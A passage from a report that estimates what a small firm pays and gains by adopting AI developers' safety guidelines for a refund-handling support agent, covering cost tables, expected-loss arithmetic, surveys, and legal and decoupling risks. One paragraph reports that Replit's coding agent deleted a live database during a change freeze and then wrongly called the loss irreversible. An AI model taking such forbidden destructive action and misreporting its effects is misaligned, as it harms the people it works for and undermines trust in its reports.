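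Published guidelines also tend to state an aim without explaining how to achieve it. CSET lists missing implementation details among the problems organisations face with AI guidance. To follow a one-line guideline such as "Watch for unusual behaviour", somebody has to define "unusual", write the check, choose who receives the alert, decide what that person may do about it and arrange cover for their holidays. An engineer who estimates from the guideline alone, without listing these tasks, will miss most of the hours.

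Running costs are the easiest to underestimate. Each alert still takes five minutes to review in the fifth year, and the number of alerts grows with the business. For a monitor that reads every conversation, the 85 hours of alert review each month soon add up to more than the time it took to build the monitor.

Finally, estimates tend to be too optimistic. Software projects take about 30% more effort than planned on average, and engineers at a small firm also have to fix the website and answer colleagues' questions. The three-point formula corrects for this only if the pessimistic figure is realistic.

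### The tailored set: $45,000 in the first year

The following totals are assumptions, like every other figure for the example firm. We price all labour at $100 an hour and convert purchases to hours at the same rate.

| Building the tailored set | Optimistic hours | Likely hours | Pessimistic hours | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on 60 published controls and record the reasons | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
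| Narrow permissions, separate account, isolated server | 15 | 25 | 65 | 30 |
| Action log | 20 | 40 | 100 | 47 |
| Approval screen for refunds above $100 | 12 | 24 | 60 | 28 |
| Spending caps and off switches | 10 | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Classifier for refund conversations | 15 | 30 | 75 | 35 |
| First 300 test conversations | 14 | 22 | 42 | 24 |
| Consultant for two days, at $2,400 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
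| Training for ten support employees | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | | **250** |

The spread of the total depends on whether the errors in the estimates are related. If they are independent, a task that overruns is partly offset by another that goes well. The firm can then square the spreads, add them and take the square root, which gives 22 hours. But the same three engineers made most of the guesses, and if they were too optimistic about the log, they were probably too optimistic about the approval screen. If every error goes the same way, the spreads add up to 53 hours. The actual spread is probably between 22 and 53 hours.

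| Running the tailored set | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Approve 150 refunds a month | 60 |
| Review 60 wrongly flagged refund requests a month | 60 |
| Answer customers who write in about those requests | 24 |
| Pay a host five cents for each of 36,000 classifier checks, or $1,800 | 18 |
| Repeat the 300 tests twice | 20 |
| Practise using the off switch once a quarter | 8 |
| Maintain the log, the keys and the exceptions register | 10 |
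| **Total** | **200** |

Building and running together take 450 hours, or $45,000, in the first year. In the second year the firm pays only for running, which costs $20,000 if it does not rehire the consultant. Paying for each classifier check costs $150 a month, compared with $730 for renting a processor all month.

### The wholesale set: $250,000 in the first year

Suppose the firm instead adopts all 60 controls in a large developer's published set and can run 50 of them. At an average of 16 hours each, those 50 take 800 hours to build. The monitor now reads every conversation and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, as in the earlier example.

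| Wholesale set | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Building 50 controls, 800 hours | $80,000 | None |
| Alert review, 85 hours a month | $102,000 | $102,000 |
| Outside testers and monitoring tools | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| On-call pay, about $77 a day | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| **Total** | **$250,000** | **$170,000** |

Of the $40,000, $24,000 pays for the monitoring model and $16,000 pays for outside testers. The monitoring cost equals a fifth of the firm's bill for model use. In its first year, the whole set costs more than ten cents per conversation, about twice as much as the model itself. The tailored set costs about two cents per conversation.

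The engineers would also need more than 13 weeks to build the wholesale set if they spent half their time on it. The $250,000 still doesn't cover any part of the ten controls that the firm cannot run, such as classifiers that read the model's activations.

The estimate assumes the monitor only raises alerts. If it also paused each flagged conversation until someone reviewed it, about 1,000 customers a month would have to wait. If a third of them wrote in and each message took six minutes to handle, the firm would spend another 400 hours a year, or $40,000.

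### How far to trust the two totals

The tailored total is close to California's figures. It includes 250 hours of building, near the bottom of the 240 to 360 hours that Behnke and colleagues allowed for automated decisions. The first-year cost is a little above the regulator's highest initial figure for a small business, and the second-year cost is a little above its annual figure. The work is different, so the comparison shows only that the total is plausible.

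In one of the early official estimates, Behnke and colleagues expected later years to cost at most 30% as much as the first, but here the second year costs 44% as much for the tailored set and 68% for the wholesale set. The difference comes from paying people to review refunds and alerts, the kind of continuing work that Genest and Williams said the California assessment left out.

The cost also depends on the hourly rate. The Department of Defense estimate for a small firm's Level 2 self-assessment averages $225 an hour because directors and outside specialists do most of the work. At that rate, the tailored set would cost about $101,000. The example firm should spend much less, since support staff can approve refunds and review flagged requests. If it has to hire contractors to build the controls, however, $100 an hour is too low.

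A 30% overrun in building costs would add $7,500 to the tailored set and $24,000 to the wholesale set. A high false alarm rate could add far more. If the wholesale monitor wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations, alert review alone would cost about $1 million a year. At 0.05%, review would cost about $12,000, and the first-year total would fall to $160,000.

The firm can measure the monitor's false alarm rate before committing to anything by running it over 10,000 old conversations, which would cost about $100 at a cent each. A rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms, which an employee could read in an afternoon, and a rate of 5% would produce about 500.

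## Estimating what adoption gains

The tailored set would cost the example firm $45,000 in its first year, and the wholesale set $250,000. The gain is the difference between outcomes with the baseline and outcomes without it. For a shop with one support agent, most of the gain comes from fewer or smaller incidents. Adopting the baseline can also save drafting time, help with sales and insurance, and in some places earn the firm legal credit, but these benefits are usually worth much less.

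### What the firm would otherwise do

Few firms would run an agent with no safeguards. If the example firm would have restricted its agent's access anyway, it gains nothing from a list that recommends the same restriction. Surveys give a rough idea of what small firms do on their own.

Australia's SME AI Pulse is a monthly survey of at least 400 owners and decision-makers at businesses with up to 500 employees. The research company Fifth Quadrant runs it for the government's National AI Centre and weights the answers by industry, state and size. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports that 43% of these businesses had adopted AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. An OECD survey of 2,018 firms in 12 countries found that 61% had, but it reached firms through online platforms, so they were more digital than average (Inc. Arabia, *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*).

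About half of the Australian businesses using AI said they check, or will check, its output before it can affect customers, the most common safeguard reported. Telling customers that they use AI and giving them a way to raise concerns were much less common. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* lists the ten practices respondents choose from. The wording covers both current and planned behaviour ("We/We will check AI results"), and nobody verifies the answers, so the true share of businesses checking output may well be below half.

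The example firm built its own agent, as many small firms now do. *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a study by Pax8, a marketplace for cloud and AI products. Of the small and medium-sized businesses already engaged with AI, 67% had built at least one AI tool that was in regular use, and 46% were building or testing agents. Only 36% had a formal review, while 41% reviewed their tools consistently but didn't document it. It is unclear whether those two figures cover every country in the study or only US firms. In the previous six months, 35% of the AI-engaged businesses had discovered unapproved AI tools. Pax8 says its March survey covered 400 US business leaders, with a margin of error of 4.9 percentage points. The company sells to these businesses and benefits if they worry about governance.

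Estimates of how many firms have a written policy vary widely. The security company ESET surveyed 4,400 decision-makers at small and mid-size businesses around the world and found that 40% of the businesses had no AI policy (WeLiveSecurity, *The SMB cybersecurity squeeze*). A survey by the accounting software company MYOB found that 85% of firms had no formal policy (Vido, 2026, *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses*). The surveys covered different groups of firms, and an owner who has emailed staff a few rules might call that a policy but not a formal one.

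Fewer organisations have safeguards for AI systems already in use than have AI governance committees. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* covers nearly 250 Australian organisations that assessed themselves with the firm's online tool. Of these, 45% had an AI risk or governance committee, but only 17% had oversight suited to autonomous systems and 20% had robust ways to detect problems after launch. Organisations that volunteer for such a test might be unusually careful, although their average score of 44 out of 100 was almost the same as the 43 in Fifth Quadrant's separate national index.

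We assume that, without a baseline, the example firm would keep its $200 refund limit, rely on the provider's filters and have an engineer read a few conversations each week. It would have no daily cap, no employee approval and no log protected against changes by the agent.

### Drafting and expert time

The time saved is the difference between the hours the firm would need to write its own rules and the hours it needs to adapt somebody else's. Suppose writing its own would take 40 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour and 20 hours from an outside specialist at $260 an hour, the rate that the US Department of Defense assumed for a small contractor's IT provider. The total would be $9,200. Tailoring a borrowed list of 60 controls would take engineers 30 hours, or $3,000, so the firm would save about $6,000. If it adopted the whole list without deciding on each control, it would save about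 $9,000.

The firm saves this money only once, and only on deciding what to build. Building an action log takes 47 hours regardless of who thought of it.

A good list is more valuable when it includes a danger the engineers had missed, such as customers splitting one large refund request into several small ones. The firm should count that benefit only once, as part of the reduction in incidents.

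### Sales and security reviews

Business customers often send a supplier a security questionnaire before they sign a contract. The firm can record how long each one takes to answer before and after it adopts a written baseline. If it answers ten a year and saves three hours on each, it gains $3,000 a year at $100 an hour.

A baseline might also help the firm win a contract. The expected gain is the contract's profit multiplied by the change in the chance of winning it. If a contract would bring in $50,000 of profit a year and the baseline raised the firm's chances by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be $5,000 a year. A firm that sells only to consumers would probably gain nothing this way.

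Some evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate for basic cybersecurity. In a survey of certificate holders, 69% said they had become more competitive after certification, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). Texaport's *10 Years of Cyber Essentials* reports that 15% of the users surveyed required their own suppliers to have the certificate, and another 33% were considering it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the scheme, but supplier requirements give firms a concrete reason to get certified.

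A developer's guideline comes with no such certificate, so the example firm would do better to send buyers the evidence column of its sorted list, which shows the firm's tests and their results.

### Insurance terms

A firm can measure an insurance gain most simply by asking an insurer to quote for the same cover with and without the baseline. It should also ask in writing whether the policy covers mistakes by an AI agent, because a lower premium isn't good value if the policy excludes them.

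UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million automatically receive £25,000 of cyber liability cover when they gain Cyber Essentials certification, according to KnowAll's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026). That would help with a minor incident but pay for very little of a $1 million one.

An insurer can set a price for certificate holders because it can compare their claims with those of other customers. Setting a price would be much harder for firms that have each adapted a developer's guideline in their own way. The example firm should put the insurance gain at zero until it has a quote.

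### Legal credit for following a framework

Some laws treat a firm more leniently if it follows a recognised framework. This leniency is worth the penalty the firm would avoid multiplied by its chance of facing that penalty. That chance is zero if the law doesn't cover the firm's product, so the firm should check this first.

**Texas** gives credit for following NIST's work. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, mostly defined by intent. For example, a business may not deploy a system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue a business under the act, and must first give it 60 days to fix the violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and $2,000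 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

A business is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback from other people or its own testing, including red teaming, and neither requires a framework. The example firm might therefore get the same protection from its consultant's two-day attack on a test copy. The firm is unlikely to need this protection, because mistakenly refunding a parcel is not on the list of prohibited uses.

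Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have offered a defence to businesses that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and fixed the violations they found. It would also have required impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces that law from 1 January 2027 and gives no credit for following NIST's framework or any other. The bill also drops the risk-management programmes, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes.

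Under the new law, businesses must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain any adverse outcome and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give businesses 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law.

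Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that small firms get no exemption. But the law covers only decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services, so it should not apply to an ordinary refund for a damaged parcel. It would probably apply if the shop used the same software to decide which customers could buy on credit.

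The attorney general's office also told businesses in October that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted to the rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the statement doesn't bind the office and gives no examples. The Chamber wants a longer delay, but it is right that a firm cannot plan around an informal promise.

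Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 set criteria for designating independent verification organisations to check AI controls and require the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This could eventually give small firms a recognised way to prove that they comply with state rules, but the laws don't give them a reason to choose a particular guideline now.

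A firm that adopts a private developer's document is unlikely to get the credit that Texas gives for following NIST's profile. It would have to persuade a court that the document was a recognised risk management framework, a term the Texas law does not define. OpenAI's frameworks are poor candidates because they govern only its own models, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief covers agent security rather than risk management as a whole.

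A cautious firm can keep the developer's controls and add a column to its spreadsheet showing which part of NIST's profile each one satisfies. At five minutes each, 60 controls would take five hours and cost $500. The column would also show parts of the profile that the firm had not addressed, which it would have to address before claiming substantial compliance.

### What incidents have cost deployers

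The best-known case against a deployer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, ended in an award of only C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which Air Canada's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

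A small loss can grow if the agent repeats the mistake. Suppose the example firm's agent made a false promise worth $200 in 0.1% of its conversations, and every customer held the firm to it. At 200 such promises a month, the firm would lose $40,000 a month, or $100,000 in two and a half months.

Deleted data can cost much more if the deployer can't restore it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data. Replit then announced that it would separate customers' test databases from their live ones. A business without a working backup could have lost the records permanently.

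Leaks can also start at a supplier. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites, and used them to copy records from the customer databases connected to it. Google's security researchers estimated that the attack affected more than 700 organisations. Many of them had only connected a chat tool to their sales records. Narrow permissions would have limited what the attackers could copy, though they would not have prevented the theft of the tokens.

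Incidents involving AI agents appear to be common. In a 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 65% reported at least one in the past year, according to Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*. The impacts included data exposure (61%) and disrupted operations (43%). The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey for Token Security, which sells security for agents. An "incident" could be anything from a brief outage to a serious leak, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how often a firm loses a large sum.

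General figures for cyber incidents are a rough check on the size of losses. GRC Solutions' *How Cyber Essentials helps organisations avoid a £195,000 risk* puts the average cost of a significant UK incident at £195,000, or about $250,000. The page also draws on a survey of medium and large businesses, many of which have far more to lose than a 40-person firm.

### Evidence from Cyber Essentials

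The closest evidence on whether a borrowed baseline reduces losses comes from Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls that the UK government introduced in 2014 for any organisation to adopt. At the first of its two levels, an organisation assesses itself in five technical areas, including firewalls, and an outside body verifies the answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*.

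Organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*. An earlier official figure was 80%, which CyberSmart explains came from comparing certified organisations with others that held the same insurance policy but no certificate. That comparison controls for differences in what the insurance covers, but not for differences between the organisations themselves.

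Those differences may be large, because very few organisations sign up. In February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate, The Record reported. Certified organisations are more likely to have a capable IT manager or a customer that insists on good security, and either could reduce their claims without the certificate.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful firms have a 2% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms a 10% chance, and the certificate has no effect on either. If 90% of certified firms are careful, their average claim rate is

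0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

If only 20% of the other firms are careful, their average is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

Certified firms would make 67% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing. With these claim rates, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 80%, so a real gap of 92% would mean either that the certificate helped or that the two groups differed even more. We cannot tell which from the insurance figures.

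Selection can also make policies and safeguards look useless, and a simple comparison of incident rates might even suggest that they cause incidents. ESET found that AI policies were more common at companies that had already suffered an incident. In the Australian Responsible AI Index, organisations with high-risk uses had adopted safeguards at nearly double the rate of those with low-risk uses, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool*.

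The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, which independent researchers carried out in 2023, surveyed organisations that use the scheme. The government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that 82% of certified organisations were confident in the scheme's protection. CyberSmart reports that 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These answers are opinions from organisations that had already chosen the scheme, not measurements of their losses.

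Cyber Essentials also deals with an easier problem, because many common attacks exploit the same few weaknesses everywhere. One short list can therefore help both a bakery and a law firm. A support agent's mistakes depend more on its tools, its instructions and the shop's own rules.

There is no well-known equivalent study for AI guidelines. In the nearest surveys, organisations report benefits themselves. *Responsible AI Index 2025 Released* (2025) reports that 30% of organisations in Australia said responsible AI practices had made them more productive, but that figure does not show whether the practices prevented any losses.

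A better study would offer small firms chosen by lottery free help adopting a baseline, then compare their losses with those of the firms not chosen. The lottery would spread careful firms across both groups. Because large incidents are rare, the study would need thousands of firms or several years.

### The example firm's expected loss

Expected annual loss is the sum, over possible incidents, of yearly probability times cost. For the example firm, we assume a 10% chance of an incident costing $1 million and a 50% chance of one costing $100,000:

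0.10 × $1,000,000 + 0.50 × $100,000 = $150,000

The larger incident might be a leak of customer records, with costs for lawyers, customer notices and lost business. The smaller one might be a fault in the refund system. The 50% figure is probably high, because a shop with one agent is simpler than most organisations that employ security professionals, and many of those organisations' incidents must cost far less than $100,000.

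If the two incidents are independent, the firm has a 45% chance of losing nothing in a given year, a 45% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $1 million or more. The expected loss of $150,000 is an average of these outcomes, not the loss in a typical year. Two-thirds of it comes from an incident expected about once in ten years.

We then assume that the tailored set cuts the expected loss by 50% and the wholesale set by 60%.

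| | No baseline | Tailored set | Wholesale set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 million incident | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Chance of a $100,000 incident | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Expected annual loss | $150,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| Annual gain | None | $75,000 | $90,000 |

These percentages have a very weak basis and don't come from Cyber Essentials or any other study. The wholesale set is assumed to do slightly better because its monitor checks every conversation and so might catch problems that never reach the refund classifier. But a large developer's list may well lack a daily cap on refunds, in which case the tailored set could be more effective.

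The effect of some individual controls is easier to estimate. With the $6,000 daily cap, a runaway refund fault would need at least 17 days to cost $100,000, and the nightly comparison of records should reveal it on the first day. The cap reduces the loss from this fault by far more than 50%, but it does nothing to prevent a leak. The firm can get a better estimate than a single percentage by going through its likely incidents and asking which control would have stopped each one and how soon.

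The firm will not be able to correct the estimate quickly from experience. Its chance of a year without incidents is 45% with no baseline and about 71% with the tailored set. A first year without incidents is therefore only weak evidence that the controls work, because the firm could easily have been lucky.

The gain also depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Chance of a $1 million incident | Chance of a $100,000 incident | Expected annual loss | Gain from a 20% reduction | Gain from a 50% reduction | Gain from a 60% reduction |
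|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | $30,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| 10% | 50% | $150,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| 20% | 50% | $250,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 |

Using 60% instead of 50% changes the estimate much less than moving from one row to another, so a firm with limited time should focus on estimating the probability and cost of its worst incident.

The gain can be smaller if the engineers would have added some controls without any list, or if the firm has insurance. If the engineers' own controls would have cut the expected loss to $120,000, the tailored set would gain $45,000 a year instead of $75,000, though it would also cost less because part of the work would already be done. If an insurance policy paid everything above the first $50,000 of each incident, the firm's own expected loss would be $30,000, and halving it would save only $15,000. The rest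 of the saving would go to the insurer, unless the firm could negotiate a lower premium.

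## What goes wrong when guidelines are adopted wholesale

The assumed 60% cut in the example firm's losses depends on the controls addressing the firm's own risks and on the firm running them. Wholesale adoption makes both less certain, because nobody has to examine each control before the firm accepts it. It can also create new problems, such as a public promise the firm cannot keep.

### Rules written for the developer's risks

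A developer writes guidelines about the harms that worry it most and the laws that bind it. A firm that adopts the whole document also adopts this limited scope, which is easy to miss because a long, professional text can look complete.

Developers openly state the limits of what their safety policies cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says it did not design the policy to be comprehensive. Anthropic covers other harms in its usage policy and many legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI limits its Preparedness Framework to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $100 billion in damage would be 100,000 times the damage from the worst incident assumed for the example firm.

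The deployer's own legal duties are the most important omission. In the EU, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed some of these duties, but others already apply:

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | Already applies |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers of systems that talk to people | 2 August 2026 |
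| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way | Providers of systems that generate them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Follow the rules for deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Follow the same rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

If the example firm serves EU customers, it is probably both the provider and the deployer of its agent, so it has to tell customers that they are talking to software. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the July amendment did not postpone this duty. The firm should also ask its model provider who is responsible for marking generated text. Its staff training counts towards the EU AI Act's AI literacy duty, which Data Protection Report's *The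 EU AI Act* (2026) describes as slightly changed but still in force.

The high-risk rules cover uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. *Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to follow the system's instructions for use. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

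A refund agent is not on the high-risk list, but it would become a high-risk system if the shop's managers set it to screen job applications. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The shop would then face the provider's much heavier testing and documentation duties, which it could not have learned about from a frontier developer's safety framework.

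The guidelines leave similar gaps on sector rules and consumer law. A US lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons, whatever software it used. In the EU, customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, and the shop has to refund them. Almost all the example firm's refund controls prevent payments it should not make. An agent that wrongly refused every legal cancellation would pass all of them.

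The firm usually discovers the gap when a regulator, a lawyer or an angry customer asks about something that no control on the list addresses. It can find the gap earlier by listing the countries it sells to and the decisions its agent influences, then paying a lawyer for an hour or two to name the duties that follow. It should add each duty to its baseline with a test. For cancellations, an engineer could include 20 valid requests among the 300 test conversations and check that the agent accepts every one.

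Supporters of wholesale adoption can fairly answer that nobody offers a safety framework as a substitute for the law, and that the firm could adopt all 60 controls and keep a separate list of its legal duties. But a firm that chose wholesale adoption because it lacked the time or knowledge to think about its own risks may never write that list.

### Adoption on paper

Wholesale adoption makes it easier for a firm to approve guidelines without putting them into practice. Managers can approve a document in an afternoon, but changing how people work takes months, and the approval may already satisfy whoever asked for it. An engineer who tailors the list has to write something beside "keep a log that the agent cannot edit", and will notice if no such log exists. If the firm has accepted the whole list, its engineers may never check whether they have one.

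Organisation researchers call this gap between formal rules and daily work "decoupling". Much of the evidence comes from the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards and the ISO 14001 environmental management standard. Firms can have both types of management system certified.

In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed 172 ISO 9000-certified firms in China. Some used the required procedures in everyday work, while others complied mainly for show. Firms implemented the standard more thoroughly if their customers cared about it, monitored compliance and were likely to punish failures. Because managers described their own firms, the survey may understate how much compliance was for show.

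*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found a good deal of ceremonial behaviour, with paperwork that demonstrated conformity to outsiders but had little connection to daily work. Nine cases cannot show how common this decoupling is, but interviews can reveal behaviour that a questionnaire misses.

*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) reports that, among US facilities certified under ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly.

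In a small firm, the signs of wholesale adoption are easy to find once somebody looks. Every control is marked "done", but none has a test result. Employees approve refunds within seconds of opening them, and nobody can remember when the off switch last stopped one. An empty exceptions register is also suspicious, because a firm of 40 people probably can't run everything a frontier developer runs.

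The remedy is to count a control as adopted only after it has passed a test, and to keep checking it. Once a quarter, someone who did not build the controls could pick five at random and ask each owner for recent evidence. At 15 minutes a control, this takes five hours a year and costs the example firm $500. The firm could also share the test results with its largest business customer, since Christmann and Taylor's survey suggests that attentive customers improve compliance.

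Other research on the same standards supports the opposite view. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched adopters of ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. Better-run firms are more likely to join, and both pairs of researchers tried to correct for this, but neither could completely rule it out as an explanation.

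So standards can improve practice on average even if many adopters do little. But an ISO certificate requires repeated visits by an outside auditor, and a firm that adopts a developer's guideline has no auditor unless it hires one, so its results are likely to be worse than those of the average certified firm.

### Promises the firm does not keep

Adopting guidelines without carrying them all out becomes a legal problem when the firm tells people it follows them. In the wholesale estimate, the example firm can run 50 of the 60 published controls. If the firm states on its website that "we follow all of this developer's safety guidelines", the statement is false from the first day because the firm can't run the other 10.

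Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The Commission does not have to prove that the firm meant to mislead anyone.

A deployer that claims to follow somebody else's standard runs a risk much like the one in a 2016 case against Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which makes software for dentists. The company advertised that its product encrypted patient data to industry standards. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the product used a weaker method than the one NIST recommended. The company settled, paid $250,000 and had to notify its customers.

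A company can be accused of deception for breaking a published promise through carelessness. In 2001, an employee of the drug maker Eli Lilly sent a message that revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders about their medication, mostly the antidepressant Prozac. The company had promised to protect their privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that this promise was deceptive because Lilly had not trained and supervised its staff well enough to keep it, and Lilly settled in 2002.

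The Commission generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive claim, but its orders often last 20 years, and breaking one can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Most US states have similar laws, many of which let customers sue. EU law treats a false claim to have signed a code of conduct as unfair in all circumstances.

Internal rules also create a legal risk, because someone suing for negligence can point to a rule the firm wrote and ignored. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that US courts often consult, treats a departure from one's own standard as relevant evidence of negligence, but does not treat that standard as the legal one.

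*Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in 2002, illustrates both points. A customer slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store, and the jury saw the company's employee rules on dealing with spills. It put the damages at $600,000 and reduced them to $420,000 because the customer was partly at fault. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors they could treat the rules as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. It held that jurors must apply an objective standard, since a company may ask more of its staff than the law does, but it did not bar them from seeing the rules.

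Suppose the example firm copies OpenAI's rule that staff pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. An alert arrives at 1 a.m. and an engineer reads it at 8 a.m., after the agent has been leaking customer addresses for seven hours. The customers' lawyer can begin by showing that the firm missed its own deadline by six and a half hours, whereas without the rule the lawyer would need to establish how quickly a small firm ought to respond. Wrongful refunds carry much less of this risk because the firm itself loses the money.

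Even the company that wrote a rule may break it. Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). According to the review, the latest evaluations had finished three days later than the policy's three-month interval allowed, and some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval to six months, a change that a deployer who had adopted the policy wholesale could not make without departing from the text.

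Large developers also have legal reasons to be cautious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine them up to $1 million per violation of their own frameworks. It also found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" to important actions such as pausing development. If a deployer copies such a phrase, nobody can test whether it is following the rule. Copying a precise deadline avoids that problem, but the deployer may miss the deadline.

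The first sign of trouble is usually a difference between the sales page and the exceptions register. The firm can prevent it by claiming only what it can prove:

| Tempting claim | Why it may be false | Safer claim |
|---|---|---|
| "We follow the industry's AI security guidelines" | The firm has replaced or dropped some controls | "We used the Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief as a starting point for our safeguards" |
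| "We monitor our AI around the clock" | Nobody reads alerts at night | "Our software rejects any refund above $200, day and night" |
| "A person checks every refund" | Employees approve only refunds above $100 | "An employee approves every refund above $100" |

Specific claims can also become false. If the firm raises the approval limit to $150, it must update its website the same day, so it should list each public claim with the controls it depends on. Internal rules need the same care. The firm can keep a rule such as "A serious alert switches off refunds automatically" even at one in the morning, because nobody has to act.

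The exceptions register may end up in court. An entry that reads "dropped to save time" would look bad, while one that records the risk, the substitute and the test result would show that the firm had thought about safety. Destroying these records, or not keeping them, would be worse, both legally and for the people who run the agent.

The best argument for an ambitious promise is that it puts pressure on whoever makes it. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. A public deadline might similarly push a busy shop to finish its action log. But Anthropic had the staff to build what it had promised. The example firm can get the same pressure by promising one control that it is able to run.

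### Revisions for the developer's reasons

A developer revises its guidelines when its models, competitors or legal duties change. These revisions may have nothing to do with a shop's AI support agent, but a deployer that promises to follow "the current version" accepts all of them in advance.

Anthropic made the best-known revision on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not put those measures in place. Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment and moved some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

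Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME much the same thing about competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

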